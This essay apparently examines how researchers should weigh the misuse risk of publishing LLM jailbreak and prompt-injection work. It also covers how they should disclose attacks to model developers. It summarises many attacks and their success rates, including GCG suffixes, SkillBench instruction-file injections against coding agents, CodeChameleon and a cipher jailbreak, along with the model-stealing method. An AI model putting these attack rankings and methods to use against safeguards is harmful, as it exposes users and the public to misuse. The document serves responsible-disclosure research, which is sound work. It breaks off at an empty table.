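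Any dedicated team would probably have discovered the attack in time. Zou and colleagues ask why such a simple attack did not already exist, and suggest that earlier researchers were busy with easier problems such as fooling text classifiers. If so, the obstacle was mostly a lack of interest, which would not have lasted long after chatbots became popular. But Shevlane and Dafoe distinguish between having an idea and rebuilding it from a paper. They describe two master's students who replicated GPT-2, a model whose full version OpenAI had held back in 2019, to show that partial publication was futile. The students worked from a published description, so their success is evidence that people can copy an idea, but weaker evidence that they could have had it themselves. Even if discovery was inevitable, publication made it happen sooner, and any harm done in the meantime is part of what the release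 added.

The remark about handmade jailbreaks is the best part of the argument, because it compares the attack with something misusers could actually use. But it is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, which describes automated attacks as substantially faster and more effective than manual ones.

In hindsight, Zou and colleagues' conclusion looks about right. Souly, Lu and colleagues found in *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) that two versions of GCG still worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo but not on GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 70B, and suggested that developers may have trained newer models against such strings. They also knew of no real-world harm from jailbreaks beyond minor damage to companies' reputations. But the conclusion depended largely on how little the models of 2023 could do for a criminal. Zou and colleagues expected the risk to grow as models began to act on their own, so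 a team that repeats their argument now would have to show again that the added harm is small "for the time being".

### Assessing each part of a release separately

Souly and colleagues had several things to release, and their ethics statement assesses the risk of each. Their benchmark, StrongREJECT, consists of 313 forbidden requests and an automatic judge. The paper also compares 37 published jailbreaks.

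The team judged the requests by asking whether someone without expertise could use a search engine to write a top-scoring answer in under an hour. If so, publishing the request or a model's answer to it adds little harm. They also removed requests whose answers might reveal dangerous and obscure information, and avoided details of subjects such as torture and child abuse. Some people would not spend an hour searching, but the test is easy to apply and readers can check the result. The team points out that the test does not extend to jailbreaks, because a jailbreak works on any question, not just those in the benchmark.

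Their analysis of the judge is less reassuring, because judges can guide automated attacks. The team had not tested how well this judge holds up when someone optimises against it, so they say the risk is difficult to assess. In the worst case, it would make automated attacks more effective than existing judges do. This is a good example of disclosing an uncertainty that the word "minimal" would have hidden.

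Souly and colleagues judge the risk of releasing their comparison of jailbreaks to be low because all the techniques were already public. That is not enough to show the risk is low, because the comparison also shows which techniques work best. The best single technique scored 0.74 out of 1 against GPT-4o, while most scored below 0.2, so someone choosing from the literature at random would usually have picked a weak one. The ranking saves a misuser that trial and error. It saves defenders the same work, and that benefit may well outweigh the harm.

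The study also gives a reason to distrust attack success rates as estimates of $q_g$. Yong, Menghini and Bach had reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 for translating requests into Scots Gaelic. When Souly and colleagues repeated one of the published successes, the full answers contained no usable information. They also found that the jailbreaks best at overcoming refusals tended to make models less capable, both when a model without safety training answered forbidden requests and when GPT-4o answered ordinary exam questions. A team that uses its reported success rate as the misuser's chance of success will therefore often overestimate the harm.

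### Attacks that fail on current models

Saban (2026) argues in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* that releasing a set of 56 handwritten prompt injections adds little risk of misuse because the attacks no longer work. The injections target AI agents that use a web browser. In 140 attempts on multi-step tasks, none succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4, two leading models of spring 2026.

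Zero successes in 140 attempts is consistent with a success rate as high as 2.6% per attempt, the 95% upper bound. At that rate, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 93% chance of at least one success. Saban ran another 100 attempts in which a program added random text to the injections and kept whatever worked best. None succeeded, but the program had only five tries for each combination of task and injection, so an attacker who made more tries might succeed.

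Older models are also still in use. On simple one-step tasks, the injections worked 6% to 7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, mostly by getting the agent to stop early, which is a minor harm. Saban acknowledges this. The continued use of older models matters more for prompt injections than for jailbreaks. Someone who wants a jailbreak chooses which model to use, and gains little from breaking a weak one when uncensored open models are free. With a prompt injection, the victim has chosen the model, and the attacker can look for victims who have not upgraded.

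A more serious problem is that the same release includes a second collection, SkillBench, which Saban used to attack coding agents through instruction files that the agents load. One method succeeded in all 40 attempts against Sonnet 4.6, and another in 79 of 100 against GPT-5.4. Both models resisted every multi-step browser attack. Saban's answers on misuse, in the checklist that the NeurIPS machine learning conference requires, rely on the browser result and don't mention SkillBench. The argument may hold for the browser injections, but it doesn't apply to the SkillBench attacks, which the paper reports as working.

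Saban warns readers not to cite the browser result as evidence that such agents are safe. The injections imitate attacks from earlier papers. The researchers never released the exact text of those attacks, and the originals might still work. The same caution applies to the claim about misuse, because a failed imitation is weak evidence about the risk of releasing the original.

### What defenders gain

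The term $B$ in the formula is often the least examined part of an ethics statement. The usual argument for it is that defenders lack time. Lent and colleagues argue that if authors withhold their code, criminals may profit from the delay while honest engineers rebuild the attack. They add that secrecy is hard to maintain and gives a false sense of security.

Coding agents weaken this argument, since defenders can also use them to rebuild an attack, but it still holds for attacks that depend on exact wording. Saban wrote the browser injections by hand from the prose descriptions in earlier papers, and they failed, although several of those papers had reported success rates well above 40%. The newer models may explain part of the difference, but Saban thinks most of it comes from the original wording, which researchers had found by automatic optimisation. If that is right, a description alone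 gives neither defenders a realistic test nor misusers a working attack, so releasing the optimised text would raise both $q_g$ and $B$.

The estimate also depends on whether the attack teaches defenders anything. *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025) argues that many attacks don't. According to this essay, the first jailbreak papers exposed a real weakness and a few later ones found new ways to exploit it, but most now aim for slightly higher success rates on well-known weaknesses. Its main example is new fictional scenarios for role-playing jailbreaks. By contrast, it says, the research that mattered on buffer overflows, an old type of software flaw, introduced new kinds of exploitation or new defences. It also notes that researchers still test models with the original GCG attack and ignore its slightly improved successors.

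This is a persuasive criticism of research priorities. For release decisions, it implies that $B$ is close to zero for many papers, so even a small rise in misuse would outweigh it. However, if newer models resist GCG because developers trained against that 2023 attack, testing only with GCG will make those models look safer than they are. A variant that breaks models that resist the standard attacks is useful to defenders even if it contains no new idea. It is also more useful to misusers than a five-point improvement against an old model would be.

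### What happened when people published exploit code

Researchers on ordinary software have argued about disclosure for decades, and they have something that researchers on jailbreaks mostly lack: records of real attacks.

Criminals copy published work. *Attackers Crib Exploit Code, But Net Benefit For Defenders*, a 2013 Dark Reading article, describes an analysis of 18 exploits in the 20 leading crime packs, which are toolkits for breaking into victims' computers. The crucial code in each exploit came from a security company's blog post, an earlier espionage attack, or information released by a security researcher. The analyst still thought public disclosure helped defenders more than it hurt them.

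In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) compared attacks on fully disclosed flaws with attacks on flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more targets, and it raised the risk of a first attack. Attacks came earlier, but their total volume did not change. The effect was larger when many flaws became public at once, perhaps because attackers take advantage of overstretched defenders.

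Timing matters in other studies too. In *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase With Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) found that a patch for a previously unknown flaw caused a spike in attacks, which then gradually declined. Attacks on secret flaws rose slowly until publication and fell rapidly afterwards. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) summarises a study by Bilge and Dumitras of 18 flaws that attackers had used before anyone disclosed them. After disclosure, the volume of attacks grew by as much as 100,000 times. That is the largest increase in a small sample, and attacks may have declined later.

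These studies concern disclosure of the flaw, but Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute studied the release of working exploit code, as Help Net Security reports in *When exploit code precedes a patch, attackers gain a massive head start*. When the code came out before a patch, attackers stayed ahead of defenders for about 98 days. Attackers used flaws that had both public code and known exploitation 15 times as often as other flaws, and against six times as many companies. The study found little evidence that public code led to faster detection or repairs.

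The fifteenfold difference probably overstates the effect of the code. Researchers like to write exploits for widely used software, which criminals would attack anyway. The study's team says it ruled out several other explanations, but it could not randomly assign public code to flaws. The link looks weaker in the study's other figures. Public code existed for 6.5% of flaws, and attackers had exploited only about a fifth of those, while roughly two-thirds of the exploitation seen in companies involved no known public code. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) also describes public code and real attacks as "only loosely linked".

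Newer evidence also suggests that defenders could get more out of public exploit code than they have. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) presents a system that turns published exploits into rules for spotting attacks in a computer's logs. Of 45 flaws in its evaluation, 33 had public exploit code, which appeared a median of 22 days before the first published detection rule. A defender who could convert the code immediately would gain about three weeks. This is compatible with the Kenna finding, since defenders may have had the information but no quick way to use it. The approach is limited because standard logging picks up traces of only about 60% of the published exploits.

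### How far this carries over to language models

The software evidence applies most directly to offensive agents that produce exploits for particular programs, because these exploits target ordinary software. Once an exploit is public, it does not matter much whether a person or a model wrote it. A team whose logs contain such exploits has good reason to wait for a patch before releasing them.

Ready-made jailbreaks, like ready-made exploits, probably spread faster than descriptions and reach less skilled people. Criminals who copy exploits to save effort would presumably copy prompts for the same reason. But the size of the effect could be very different, because a working exploit gets an intruder into a computer, whereas a working jailbreak produces text that the misuser still has to turn into a fraud or a weapon. The harm per success may be much lower, or occasionally much higher.

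Shevlane and Dafoe explain that disclosure often works well for software because a patch is usually easy to write, fixes the flaw completely and spreads automatically. They expected many misuses of AI to be harder to fix because these exploit ordinary social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, though they left out the wider benefits of open science.

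Jailbreaks of commercial models don't fit either pattern neatly. A developer can change its model or filters for every user at once, which is faster than waiting for millions of people to install an update. But the change usually blocks only known versions of an attack and leaves the underlying weakness in place, and Zou and colleagues doubted whether anyone could fully fix the one they had found. With an open model, the developer can't change the copies people have already downloaded. A figure like the 98-day head start therefore has no clear equivalent for jailbreaks, because that kind of head start ends when defenders have patched enough machines.

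The best evidence on jailbreaks would come from the companies that run the models. They could use their logs to find out whether and how soon people start using an attack after a paper appears, and whether those people copy the paper's prompts or write their own. A company could publish these counts without revealing any prompts, and authors could then include an empirical estimate of $q_g - p_g$ in their ethics statements.

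## How reusing published attacks changes the analysis

Authors who build on published attacks often skip the estimate of added harm. They argue that the new paper can't add harm because the harmful requests and attack methods were already public. In the added-harm formula, this is a claim that misusers are no more likely to succeed with the release than without it.

The argument that reusing published attacks adds little risk is sometimes true. A paper that runs one well-known attack with the original code and reports an average success rate gives almost no help to someone planning misuse. But authors make the same argument for papers that add a great deal to what they reuse. They also have an incentive to do so, because USENIX Security, a leading security conference, expects a lighter analysis of established methods.

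### What reuse removes and what it can add

A paper that takes its requests from an existing behaviour set doesn't suggest new crimes, and one that takes its attacks from earlier work doesn't reveal a new way past a model's refusals. A paper that reuses both can still help people misuse models. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* suggests asking whether a release only shows that a weakness exists or also makes it much easier or cheaper to exploit, which is a more useful test than novelty.

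| What a paper adds to public attacks | How it could help a misuser |
|---|---|
| One package with many attacks | Saves finding and installing each one, and makes it easy to try them all |
| Maintained code | Keeps an old attack running when the software around it changes |
| New targets | Shows that an attack works on a kind of system nobody had tried it on |
| A higher success rate or a faster search | Makes success more likely or cheaper |
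| A ranking | Saves the trial and error of finding the best attack |
| Better scoring | Shows which of a model's harmful answers would really work |

Some authors acknowledge that reusing published attacks can add risk. *PentestChain* (2026) presents a system in which a language model looks for weaknesses in an organisation's computers by running publicly documented hacking tools. It introduces no new exploit, so the paper describes the added risk as "one of accessibility and scale, not of capability". That is more candid than claiming no risk, but for someone who couldn't operate the tools before, access to them through the system is a new capability. The system is meant to help organisations that can't afford expert testers, but it could also do an expert's work for an inexperienced intruder.

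Fang and colleagues, whose agents rebuild attacks from papers, write in their impact statement that reducing the engineering work may make misuse easier. They call for responsible release practices but don't name any. *Paper2Skill* (2026), which also turns jailbreak papers into reusable tests, acknowledges the same risk but gives more specific advice. It recommends defining what testing the user is authorized to do, reviewing each item's risks before release, and matching access conditions to those risks.

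Better scoring can make published attacks more useful to a misuser, but it is the easiest addition to overlook because it seems to add nothing to the attack. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) states that the work uses only publicly released datasets and generates no new harmful content. Its tool, SEAV, splits a model's answer into steps, checks each step against web searches, and assesses whether someone could follow the whole procedure. Of 51 answers that JailbreakBench had labelled as successful jailbreaks, SEAV rejected 26 as wrong or unusable. A list of the other 25 would be more useful to a misuser than the original 51, even though every answer on it was already public.

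Wu and colleagues recognise part of this problem. In their ethics section, they write that a more accurate judge could help attackers by showing them which answers work, and they argue that the benefit to defenders is greater. That may be right, since an inflated success rate misleads defenders too. But their argument is about what the tool does, and using public datasets does little to support it.

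### Collecting attacks in one place

Two papers from 2026 take opposite positions on whether gathering published attacks creates a risk.

In *REDPHYS*, Lou, Zheng and Zhao (2026) study models that answer questions about images of physical scenes, such as which way a car will turn. They put 12 attack methods into one public package and ran them on 13 models. When asked on the NeurIPS checklist whether the paper describes safeguards for releasing material with a high risk of misuse, they answered "not applicable", explaining that the benchmark consolidates public attack methods and releases no new attack capabilities. Under the checklist's guidelines, that answer means that the paper poses no such risk.

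The explanation leaves out several things that the package adds. One is a program that examines each scene, picks a plausible wrong answer, and creates a picture of it for the attacks to aim at. Annotators judged 73.8% of the wrong answers for driving scenes unsafe for a machine to act on. The package also applies old attacks to new targets. One of the 12 methods, which shows the model misleading text as an extra image, began as a jailbreak. Lou and colleagues used it to make models misread medical images, and it succeeded on 59% to 90% of the biomedical questions, depending on the model.

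The paper also ranks the attacks. Adding a false instruction to the text prompt worked best, producing wrong answers 64.8% of the time, compared with 32.9% without an attack. Among the attacks that alter the image, one that takes less than a second per image did slightly better than one that needs 300 rounds of optimisation, so anyone choosing between those two could skip the second.

The risk may still be small, for reasons the checklist answer doesn't give. The strongest attack requires control of the model's text input, which a stranger at the roadside wouldn't have. The attack most like a printed sticker produced wrong answers 33.0% of the time, almost exactly the rate without an attack. The team also applied every attack digitally, so the results are weak evidence of whether a camera would pick one up. An ethics statement that made these points would have been much more informative than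 "not applicable".

*Accelerating Suffix Jailbreak attacks with Prefix-Shared KV-cache* (2026) also builds on known attacks, but it answers "yes" to the same checklist question. Its code speeds up attacks of the same kind as GCG. The paper proposes a gated, research-only release without bundled harmful datasets or ready-to-run malicious scripts. This proposal at least allows that a faster version of an old attack might need a safeguard.

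In *MECHAUDIT-40*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) count collecting published attacks in one place as a risk in itself. They ran 40 published attacks on five open models, recorded 192,500 attempts, and used the results to build a detector that looks for signs of an attack in a model's internal calculations. They write in their ethics section that the framework "concentrates techniques that were previously distributed across papers and repositories", which could make harmful attacks easier to reproduce.

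They therefore divide the material into a public part and a controlled part. The public part lists the source of each attack and contains the settings, checksums, summary results, analysis scripts and harmless examples. The controlled part holds the raw harmful requests and answers, the altered models, and the working "poisoned records", which are texts planted in sources the model searches. Readers can rebuild the paper's tables from stored intermediate results, but they can't check whether the judges scored the original answers correctly.

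Guo and colleagues had a good reason to collect so many attacks, because they had to hold some back from training to test whether the detector would recognise attacks it hadn't seen. It caught 81.1% of attempts that used the held-back attacks and raised false alarms on 0.70% of harmless inputs, although the team didn't test it against attackers who were trying to evade it. The public can benefit from a better detector without having the whole collection.

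Other defenders might need the controlled part to test their own detectors, but the paper's ethics and open science sections don't explain who can get access to it or how. The public part is also of some use to an attacker. It names 40 attacks with their sources, which a coding agent could start rebuilding, and the paper reports which category worked best on each model. Splitting the release mainly prevents people from downloading everything in working order.

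### A large open collection

The largest public collection of jailbreaks, JailbreakDB, comes from a survey of 272 studies. In *SoK*, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) combined 48 sources to build it, and it contains 445,752 jailbreak prompt pairs. Each pair has a field for the developer's standing instructions and one for the user's message. The collection is openly available on Hugging Face, together with more than a million harmless prompts, which help defenders train filters to let harmless requests through as well as block attacks.

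The headline number makes the dataset seem more dangerous than it is. Some entries are plain harmful requests with no attack around them, and the "jailbreak" label covers failed attempts as well as successful ones. Many of the prompts were probably written for models that few people still use. But one column marks which entries use an evasion technique, so someone who wants to misuse the dataset can filter out the plain requests in seconds.

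A companion dataset, also open, supplies some of what JailbreakDB lacks. It contains 166,200 records of attacks on 11 models, with and without defences. Each record includes the model's response and the judges' verdicts, so a reader can look up which attacks worked against a particular model. These responses were not public before, though the attack methods may have been. The paper has no ethics statement between its conclusion and its references, so readers don't learn how the team weighed publishing the responses.

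The survey also contains unusually direct evidence that a collection of attacks can succeed on more requests than the best attack in it. Hong and colleagues ran a known attack, which uses a helper model to write part of the prompt, with four different helpers on the same 100 requests. The four versions succeeded on 27, 42, 44 and 61 requests. Someone who tried all four would have succeeded on 88.

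If the four versions had succeeded independently of one another, the expected total would be

$100 \times \left(1-(1-0.27)(1-0.42)(1-0.44)(1-0.61)\right) \approx 91$

The real total was close to this, so the versions mostly failed on different requests. These were variations on a single attack, and different attacks might share even fewer failures. An author who releases several attacks together should therefore report how often at least one of them works, because both the average and the best single result understate how effective the attacks are in combination.

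### ADVERSA: known techniques, secret wording

*ADVERSA* used an attacker model to pursue five harmful objectives against three commercial models, in 15 conversations of up to ten rounds. Four conversations ended in a jailbreak, three of them in the first round. The author didn't notify the companies, reasoning that the successful framings were already well known, but still withheld the exact prompts because they could help misusers more than they would help research.

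Withholding the prompts and not sending them to the companies each make sense alone, but the two decisions compare different things with the existing literature. The general idea of posing as an academic researcher is old, but the particular prompt that got a model's full cooperation in one round is new. If that wording is useful enough to keep from misusers, it is probably useful to the companies too, since they could test their next filter with it. Sending four prompts to three companies would have taken very little work. Researchers can ask for the prompts, but the companies, which are best placed to act on them, may not know they exist.

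The paper also withholds the descriptions of two of its five objectives, although it took all five from public benchmarks. No attack succeeded on those two, while at least one succeeded on each of the three it describes. Perhaps the withheld objectives would be more dangerous if an attack did succeed, but the paper doesn't say so.

The paper also lists the attacker model among its releases. The author built it by training an open model with 70 billion parameters on examples from three public behaviour sets, plus some synthetic ones. Training took about ten hours on one processor. The author needed this model because GPT-4 had refused about 85% of requests to write attacks. Although the materials were public, the trained model will write attack prompts that an ordinary model usually won't. The reuse argument therefore applies reasonably well to the framings but hardly at all to this model.

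### Old requests, new phrasing

In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) are more careful about what is new. They tested defences on two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. An attacker model had up to ten attempts to elicit each of 300 harmful behaviours from the public HarmBench set. This produced 664 successful attacks on defended models. Their strongest defence adds safety instructions to the prompt and has the model review its own answer before releasing it, but attacks still succeeded on 45.0% of behaviours with Qwen and 11.7% with Llama.

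In their ethics section, they say that the behaviours come unchanged from HarmBench and that only the phrasing is new. They then offer evidence that the phrasing is of limited use elsewhere. Of the attacks that had beaten a defended Qwen, 7% worked when replayed against Llama behind the same defence. They provide the dataset on request for research and don't post it openly.

Few ethics statements include a measurement like this. Based on the paper's success rates, about 486 of the 664 attacks were against Qwen, so roughly 34 of them (7%) carried over. On Llama, ordinary HarmBench prompts got past the same defences 4% to 8% of the time. The replayed attacks did about as well as prompts that anyone can download, which supports the claim that the new phrasing adds little for other models.

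The 7% figure has two weaknesses, though. Bayoumi and colleagues replayed each attack only once, even though their main finding is that a single attempt makes defences look much stronger than they are. If every attack had an independent 7% chance on each replay, about half would succeed within ten replays. The real share is probably lower, because some of the attacks may never work on Llama, but it could easily be well above 7%. They also report transfer only from the weaker model to the stronger one. Attacks that beat Llama might work on Qwen much more often.

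The choice of models is a stronger argument for release than the transfer rate is. Anyone who wants harmful text from Qwen2.5-7B can download the model and run it with no defence, and the attacker succeeded on 74.3% of behaviours in that condition. The 664 attacks would mostly help someone misuse a service that runs one of these models behind one of these defences. That risk is real but narrow, and sharing the dataset on request seems proportionate.

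Low transfer also limits the benefit. The authors say their dataset fills a gap because most public jailbreak collections target undefended models. But if the attacks rarely work on a different model, they are also a weak test for researchers defending that model. An author who argues that a release is too specific to help misusers should usually expect it to help fewer defenders as well.

### How the baseline drifts

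Another problem with the reuse argument is that small improvements to an attack can add up across papers, which no single paper would show. Suppose a public attack succeeds in 10% of attempts, and five successive papers each raise the rate by two percentage points. Each team compares its attack with the previous one and truthfully calls the increase small, but after the fifth paper the attack succeeds 20% of the time, twice as often as at the start.

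If $p_0$ is the original rate and $p_k$ is the rate after paper *k*, then

$\sum_{k=1}^{5}(p_k-p_{k-1}) = p_5-p_0 = 10 \text{ percentage points}$

With 1,000 would-be misusers, as in the earlier example, each paper adds 20 successes and the five together add 100, as many as the imaginary team would have added by publishing its finished prompts. A rule allowing any release that adds fewer than 50 successes would permit all five papers but block a single paper that added all 100.

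None of the five teams has made an error. Each release adds only 20 successes to what was public the day before, and withholding it would prevent only those 20. Shevlane and Dafoe's question about what the whole field should do is meant for cases like this. In practice, a paper can address it by comparing its attack with both the latest public attack and what was available before this line of work began. A reader could then see that a two-point step was the fifth of its kind.

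Teams can also change the baseline themselves. If a team posts its prompts with an early draft, it can truthfully call them "already public" in the final version, but that doesn't show whether posting them was a good idea. The relevant baseline is what existed before the team first released anything.

Another common mistake is to measure a new attack against the one it improves, rather than against the best attack that people can already find for the same target. In the tests by Hong and colleagues, GCG averaged 8.2% on five open models, although a longer search might have done better. GPTFUZZER averaged 84.6% on the same models. A paper that raised GCG to 50% on those models would report a large gain but give misusers little that they lacked. An attack that reached 50% on GPT-5.2 would be more worrying, because the best of the 16 attacks they ran on it reached 41.8% and the average was 4.7%.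 Comparing a new attack with the best existing one may therefore make a release look either safer or more dangerous than its authors expect.

### Conditions that come with reused material

Reused data and code may come with conditions, the simplest of which are in the licence. *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) publishes harmful objectives and examples under the CC BY 4.0 licence, so anyone who shares or adapts the dataset must credit its creators, link to the licence and note any changes. The dataset page also says that the material is solely for controlled safety evaluation, red teaming (authorised attack testing) and defensive research. CC BY allows use for any purpose, so this is probably a request rather than a legal condition, but a team that shares the data can easily pass on the request too.

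Copying an attack can be unwise even when its licence allows it. The MIT licence, for example, lets anyone repackage an attack in a more convenient form, which could increase misuse. A licence for a project's code also doesn't necessarily cover the data that comes with it.

Access conditions deserve more attention than licences because they may reflect a judgement about how dangerous the data is. *JailbreakQR*, a small dataset for testing jailbreak judges, is gated and has its own licence. Its access form asks for an institutional email address and an ORCID, an identifier for researchers, but tells applicants who lack either one to write "PLACEHOLDER". Unless the owners check applications by hand, the form records honest users but does little to stop anyone else. Even so, a team that got the data this way and then posted it openly would be overruling its creators' decision to restrict access.

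Wu and colleagues used part of *JailbreakQR* and didn't redistribute it. They provide their code and document how they built that subset and another one, whose sources were also not public. This is the right way to treat the data, but it conflicts with their ethics section, where they state that all the experiments used publicly released datasets. Data behind a form isn't public enough for the reuse argument, which depends on misusers already having the material. A gate is meant to make that less likely.

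A team in this position can still make its work repeatable by publishing the identifiers of the entries it used, the script that selects them, and checksums so that other researchers can confirm they have the same files. Anyone with access to the original can then rebuild the subset. Guo and colleagues publish source identifiers and checksums for much the same reason.

Large collections make these conditions harder to follow. Lou and colleagues record the licence of every source dataset in the data they release, but none of JailbreakDB's five columns gives a licence. Its source column may name a dataset, a larger collection that had already included that dataset, or only an attack method. Someone who wants to know the original terms for a prompt may have to trace it back through several copies, and the creator of a gated dataset would struggle to find out whether JailbreakDB contains its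 prompts.

### When an old attack works on a new model

Published attacks sometimes still work on newer models. Hong and colleagues found that CodeChameleon, a 2024 attack that disguises requests as code, succeeded on 94% of requests against GPT-4.1 and 68% against Claude Sonnet 4. An automatic judge scored these answers and nobody has checked its verdicts against human ones, so the true rates may differ. Claude Sonnet 4 gave harmful answers to only 1% of the same requests without an attack and averaged 11% across all 16 attacks, so a developer who looked only at the average could easily miss its weakness to CodeChameleon.

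*ADVERSA* treats a known type of attack as nothing to report. This is partly reasonable, because developers can read the literature and run old attacks themselves, and receiving many reports about familiar attacks would waste their time. But a developer may still not know that a particular model is vulnerable to an old attack, perhaps because they tested a slightly different version or fixed the problem in one model and brought it back in the next.

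A sensible rule would be to report an old attack to the developer when the result would probably surprise them. That includes an attack that works far better than others on the same model, one that had stopped working on an earlier version, and one that succeeds against a defence meant to block it. Before publishing the results, authors should decide whether to report the attack. A routine result, such as a role-playing prompt that occasionally works on a model with few safeguards, can reasonably go straight into the paper.

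### Questions for authors

An author who wants to argue that the attacks were already public should be able to answer these questions:

- Which items in the release did somebody else publish, and which did we make? Model answers, scores, trained models and exact wording often turn out to be ours.
- How long would it take someone with only the earlier papers to do what our release allows? A coding agent can try it, and we can report the time.
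- What is the best success rate that people can already get against the same target, and what was it before this line of work began?
- If we release several attacks together, how often does at least one of them work?
- Do readers need to know which attack worked best on which model, or would results by category serve them as well?
- Did we test whether the attacks carry over to other models, in both directions and with more than one attempt?
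- Does any reused material come with a licence or an access form, and would our release let people get round it?
- Did an old attack work so well on a current model that its developer would want to know?

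## Notifying model developers before publication

Authors who decide to tell a developer about an attack have to work out whom to contact, how long to wait before publishing, and what to do if nobody answers. Security researchers have a settled routine for this with ordinary software, but it depends on conditions that language models often don't meet.

### The routine for ordinary software

Coordinated disclosure has its own international standard, ISO 29147, and usually goes through five steps:

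1. The researcher privately sends the vendor (whoever makes the software) a description of the flaw and enough evidence to reproduce it.
2. The vendor confirms that the flaw is real and works out which versions have it.
3. The vendor writes a fix, usually a patch.
4. The two sides agree on a publication date, often at the start, so that the vendor knows how long it has.
5. The vendor, the researcher or both publish the flaw, with advice on how users can protect themselves.

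Lent and colleagues describe the first step as a best-effort duty. The researcher has to make a real attempt to reach the vendor, but doesn't need its permission to publish. A vendor that could postpone publication forever would have little reason to fix the flaw quickly. If the vendor no longer exists, the researcher can report the flaw to a computer emergency response team (CERT), a body set up partly for such cases.

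For research on language models, Lent and colleagues recommend contacting the relevant parties 60 to 90 days before any publication and acknowledging this in the paper, which none of the 80 papers they surveyed did. Posting a preprint counts as publication, so the notice period should come before it. Notifying the company before submitting to a conference also makes sense, because it spares reviewers a dilemma that Lent and colleagues recount. In it, a reviewer finds a severe flaw described in an anonymous manuscript, in software that the reviewer's employer supports, and must either break the confidentiality of peer review or leave users exposed.

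The 90-day figure is only a convention. According to Bureau of AI's *Anthropic's 30-Day AI Vulnerability Disclosure Guide*, Anthropic will cut its deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws that its Claude models find in other people's software, starting with those it reports in January 2027. That policy doesn't apply to flaws that outsiders report to Anthropic.

### A model-stealing attack that developers could fix

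Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, followed the disclosure routine for software flaws almost exactly. Their attack recovered the last layer of a commercial model through ordinary queries. To choose the next word or word fragment, a model computes *h* internal numbers and multiplies them by a large matrix, the last layer, to score every fragment in its vocabulary. Because *h* is much smaller than the vocabulary, the scores can vary in only *h* independent directions. Someone who collects more than *h* sets of scores can count these directions to find the model's internal width, then reconstruct the matrix up to a mathematical ambiguity. Recovering the layer cost less than $20 for two of OpenAI's older models.

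The team gives its timeline in a blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). They had the idea in 2020, realised in October 2023 that it would work on commercial models, built a working version in November, and notified the companies in December. Google changed its service after a 90-day period, OpenAI changed its own on 3 March 2024, and the team published after that. They had notified every service they knew to be vulnerable, and also several popular services that were not, in case a variant of the attack worked there.

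They also got OpenAI's approval before extracting anything from its models, confirmed the results with the company and deleted the data. Under the agreement, they left the size of GPT-3.5 out of the paper. Readers therefore have to trust the team's statement that OpenAI confirmed the number, which seems acceptable because nobody outside the company could safely check it anyway.

Notifying developers worked in this case because the flaw was in the interface rather than in anything the model had learned. The attack required users to be able to raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens and also see the resulting probabilities. Google and OpenAI restricted queries that combined the two features, which they could do for every customer at once. This made the attack considerably more expensive, though not impossible. Anthropic had never offered the first feature, so its models were not vulnerable.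 Several members of the team worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI, so they probably had little trouble finding the right people to tell, an advantage most authors lack.

### Where the routine breaks for language models

Many weaknesses have no patch. Lent and colleagues point out that a flaw may be built into the model, or may require prohibitively expensive retraining to fix. They give the example of LAION-5B, a public image dataset that turned out to contain child sexual abuse material. Its creators took it offline, but developers who had already trained models on it had to choose between retraining them and accepting the risk. Telling those developers was still useful because they could make the choice knowingly and warn their users.

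Even without a complete fix, a developer might use 90 days' notice to block the known version of a jailbreak and search its logs for earlier use. It might also do nothing, so it would help if authors asked in their first message what the developer could realistically do and by when.

An attack may also work on models from many companies. A flaw in ordinary software can likewise affect many products that share a component, but it's usually possible to find out which products contain it. With language models, the list of affected companies can change while researchers wait to publish. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, by Thomas Rivasseau, describes a jailbreak that failed on several older and smaller models because they weren't capable enough to follow it. A company whose current model resists such an attack may release a vulnerable one a few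 months later. This makes Carlini and colleagues' practice of telling companies that were not yet vulnerable even more sensible for jailbreaks, although each additional recipient could leak the attack.

Contacting every developer also takes time. Lent and colleagues note that their field rewards authors for testing as many models as they can, while disclosure requires personal communication with each organisation. Having 30 useful conversations with companies might take weeks, even though a computer can run the same test on 30 models overnight.

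When a model's weights are downloadable, its developer can only warn users and try to improve the next version. For these models, Lent and colleagues recommend making a best effort to notify the developer or the hosting site. If the developer is small, they suggest emailing the model paper's authors or opening an issue (a bug report) on the hosting site. These issues are often public, so a detailed one could reveal the attack. Researchers can use the issue to ask for a private contact without describing the attack.

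Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has a *Responsible Disclosure Policy* that separates flaws by whether advance notice would reduce harm. The policy provides advance notice for *security vulnerabilities*, which are reproducible, widely agreed to be undesirable, likely to help malicious users soon, and fixable by a specific and feasible technical change. It classes most problems with a model's behaviour separately, as *behavioural flaws*, so that Transluce remains free to publish its research and put pressure on developers.

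The distinction is useful, but it doesn't fit universal jailbreaks well. These get past a model's safeguards on many different requests. Transluce counts them as security vulnerabilities because they are so severe, yet they may have no specific fix. For these jailbreaks, authors might do better to ask only whether the developer could reduce the harm if notified before publication, even without a fix.

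### What happened when a researcher reported the cipher attack

Rivasseau kept an unusually detailed record of an attempt to report a jailbreak. The attack gets a model to converse in a simple substitution cipher, so that a filter for harmful text receives only gibberish. It worked to some degree against models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

| Company | What Rivasseau sent in 2026, and where | Reply | Later change that Rivasseau noted |
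|---|---|---|---|
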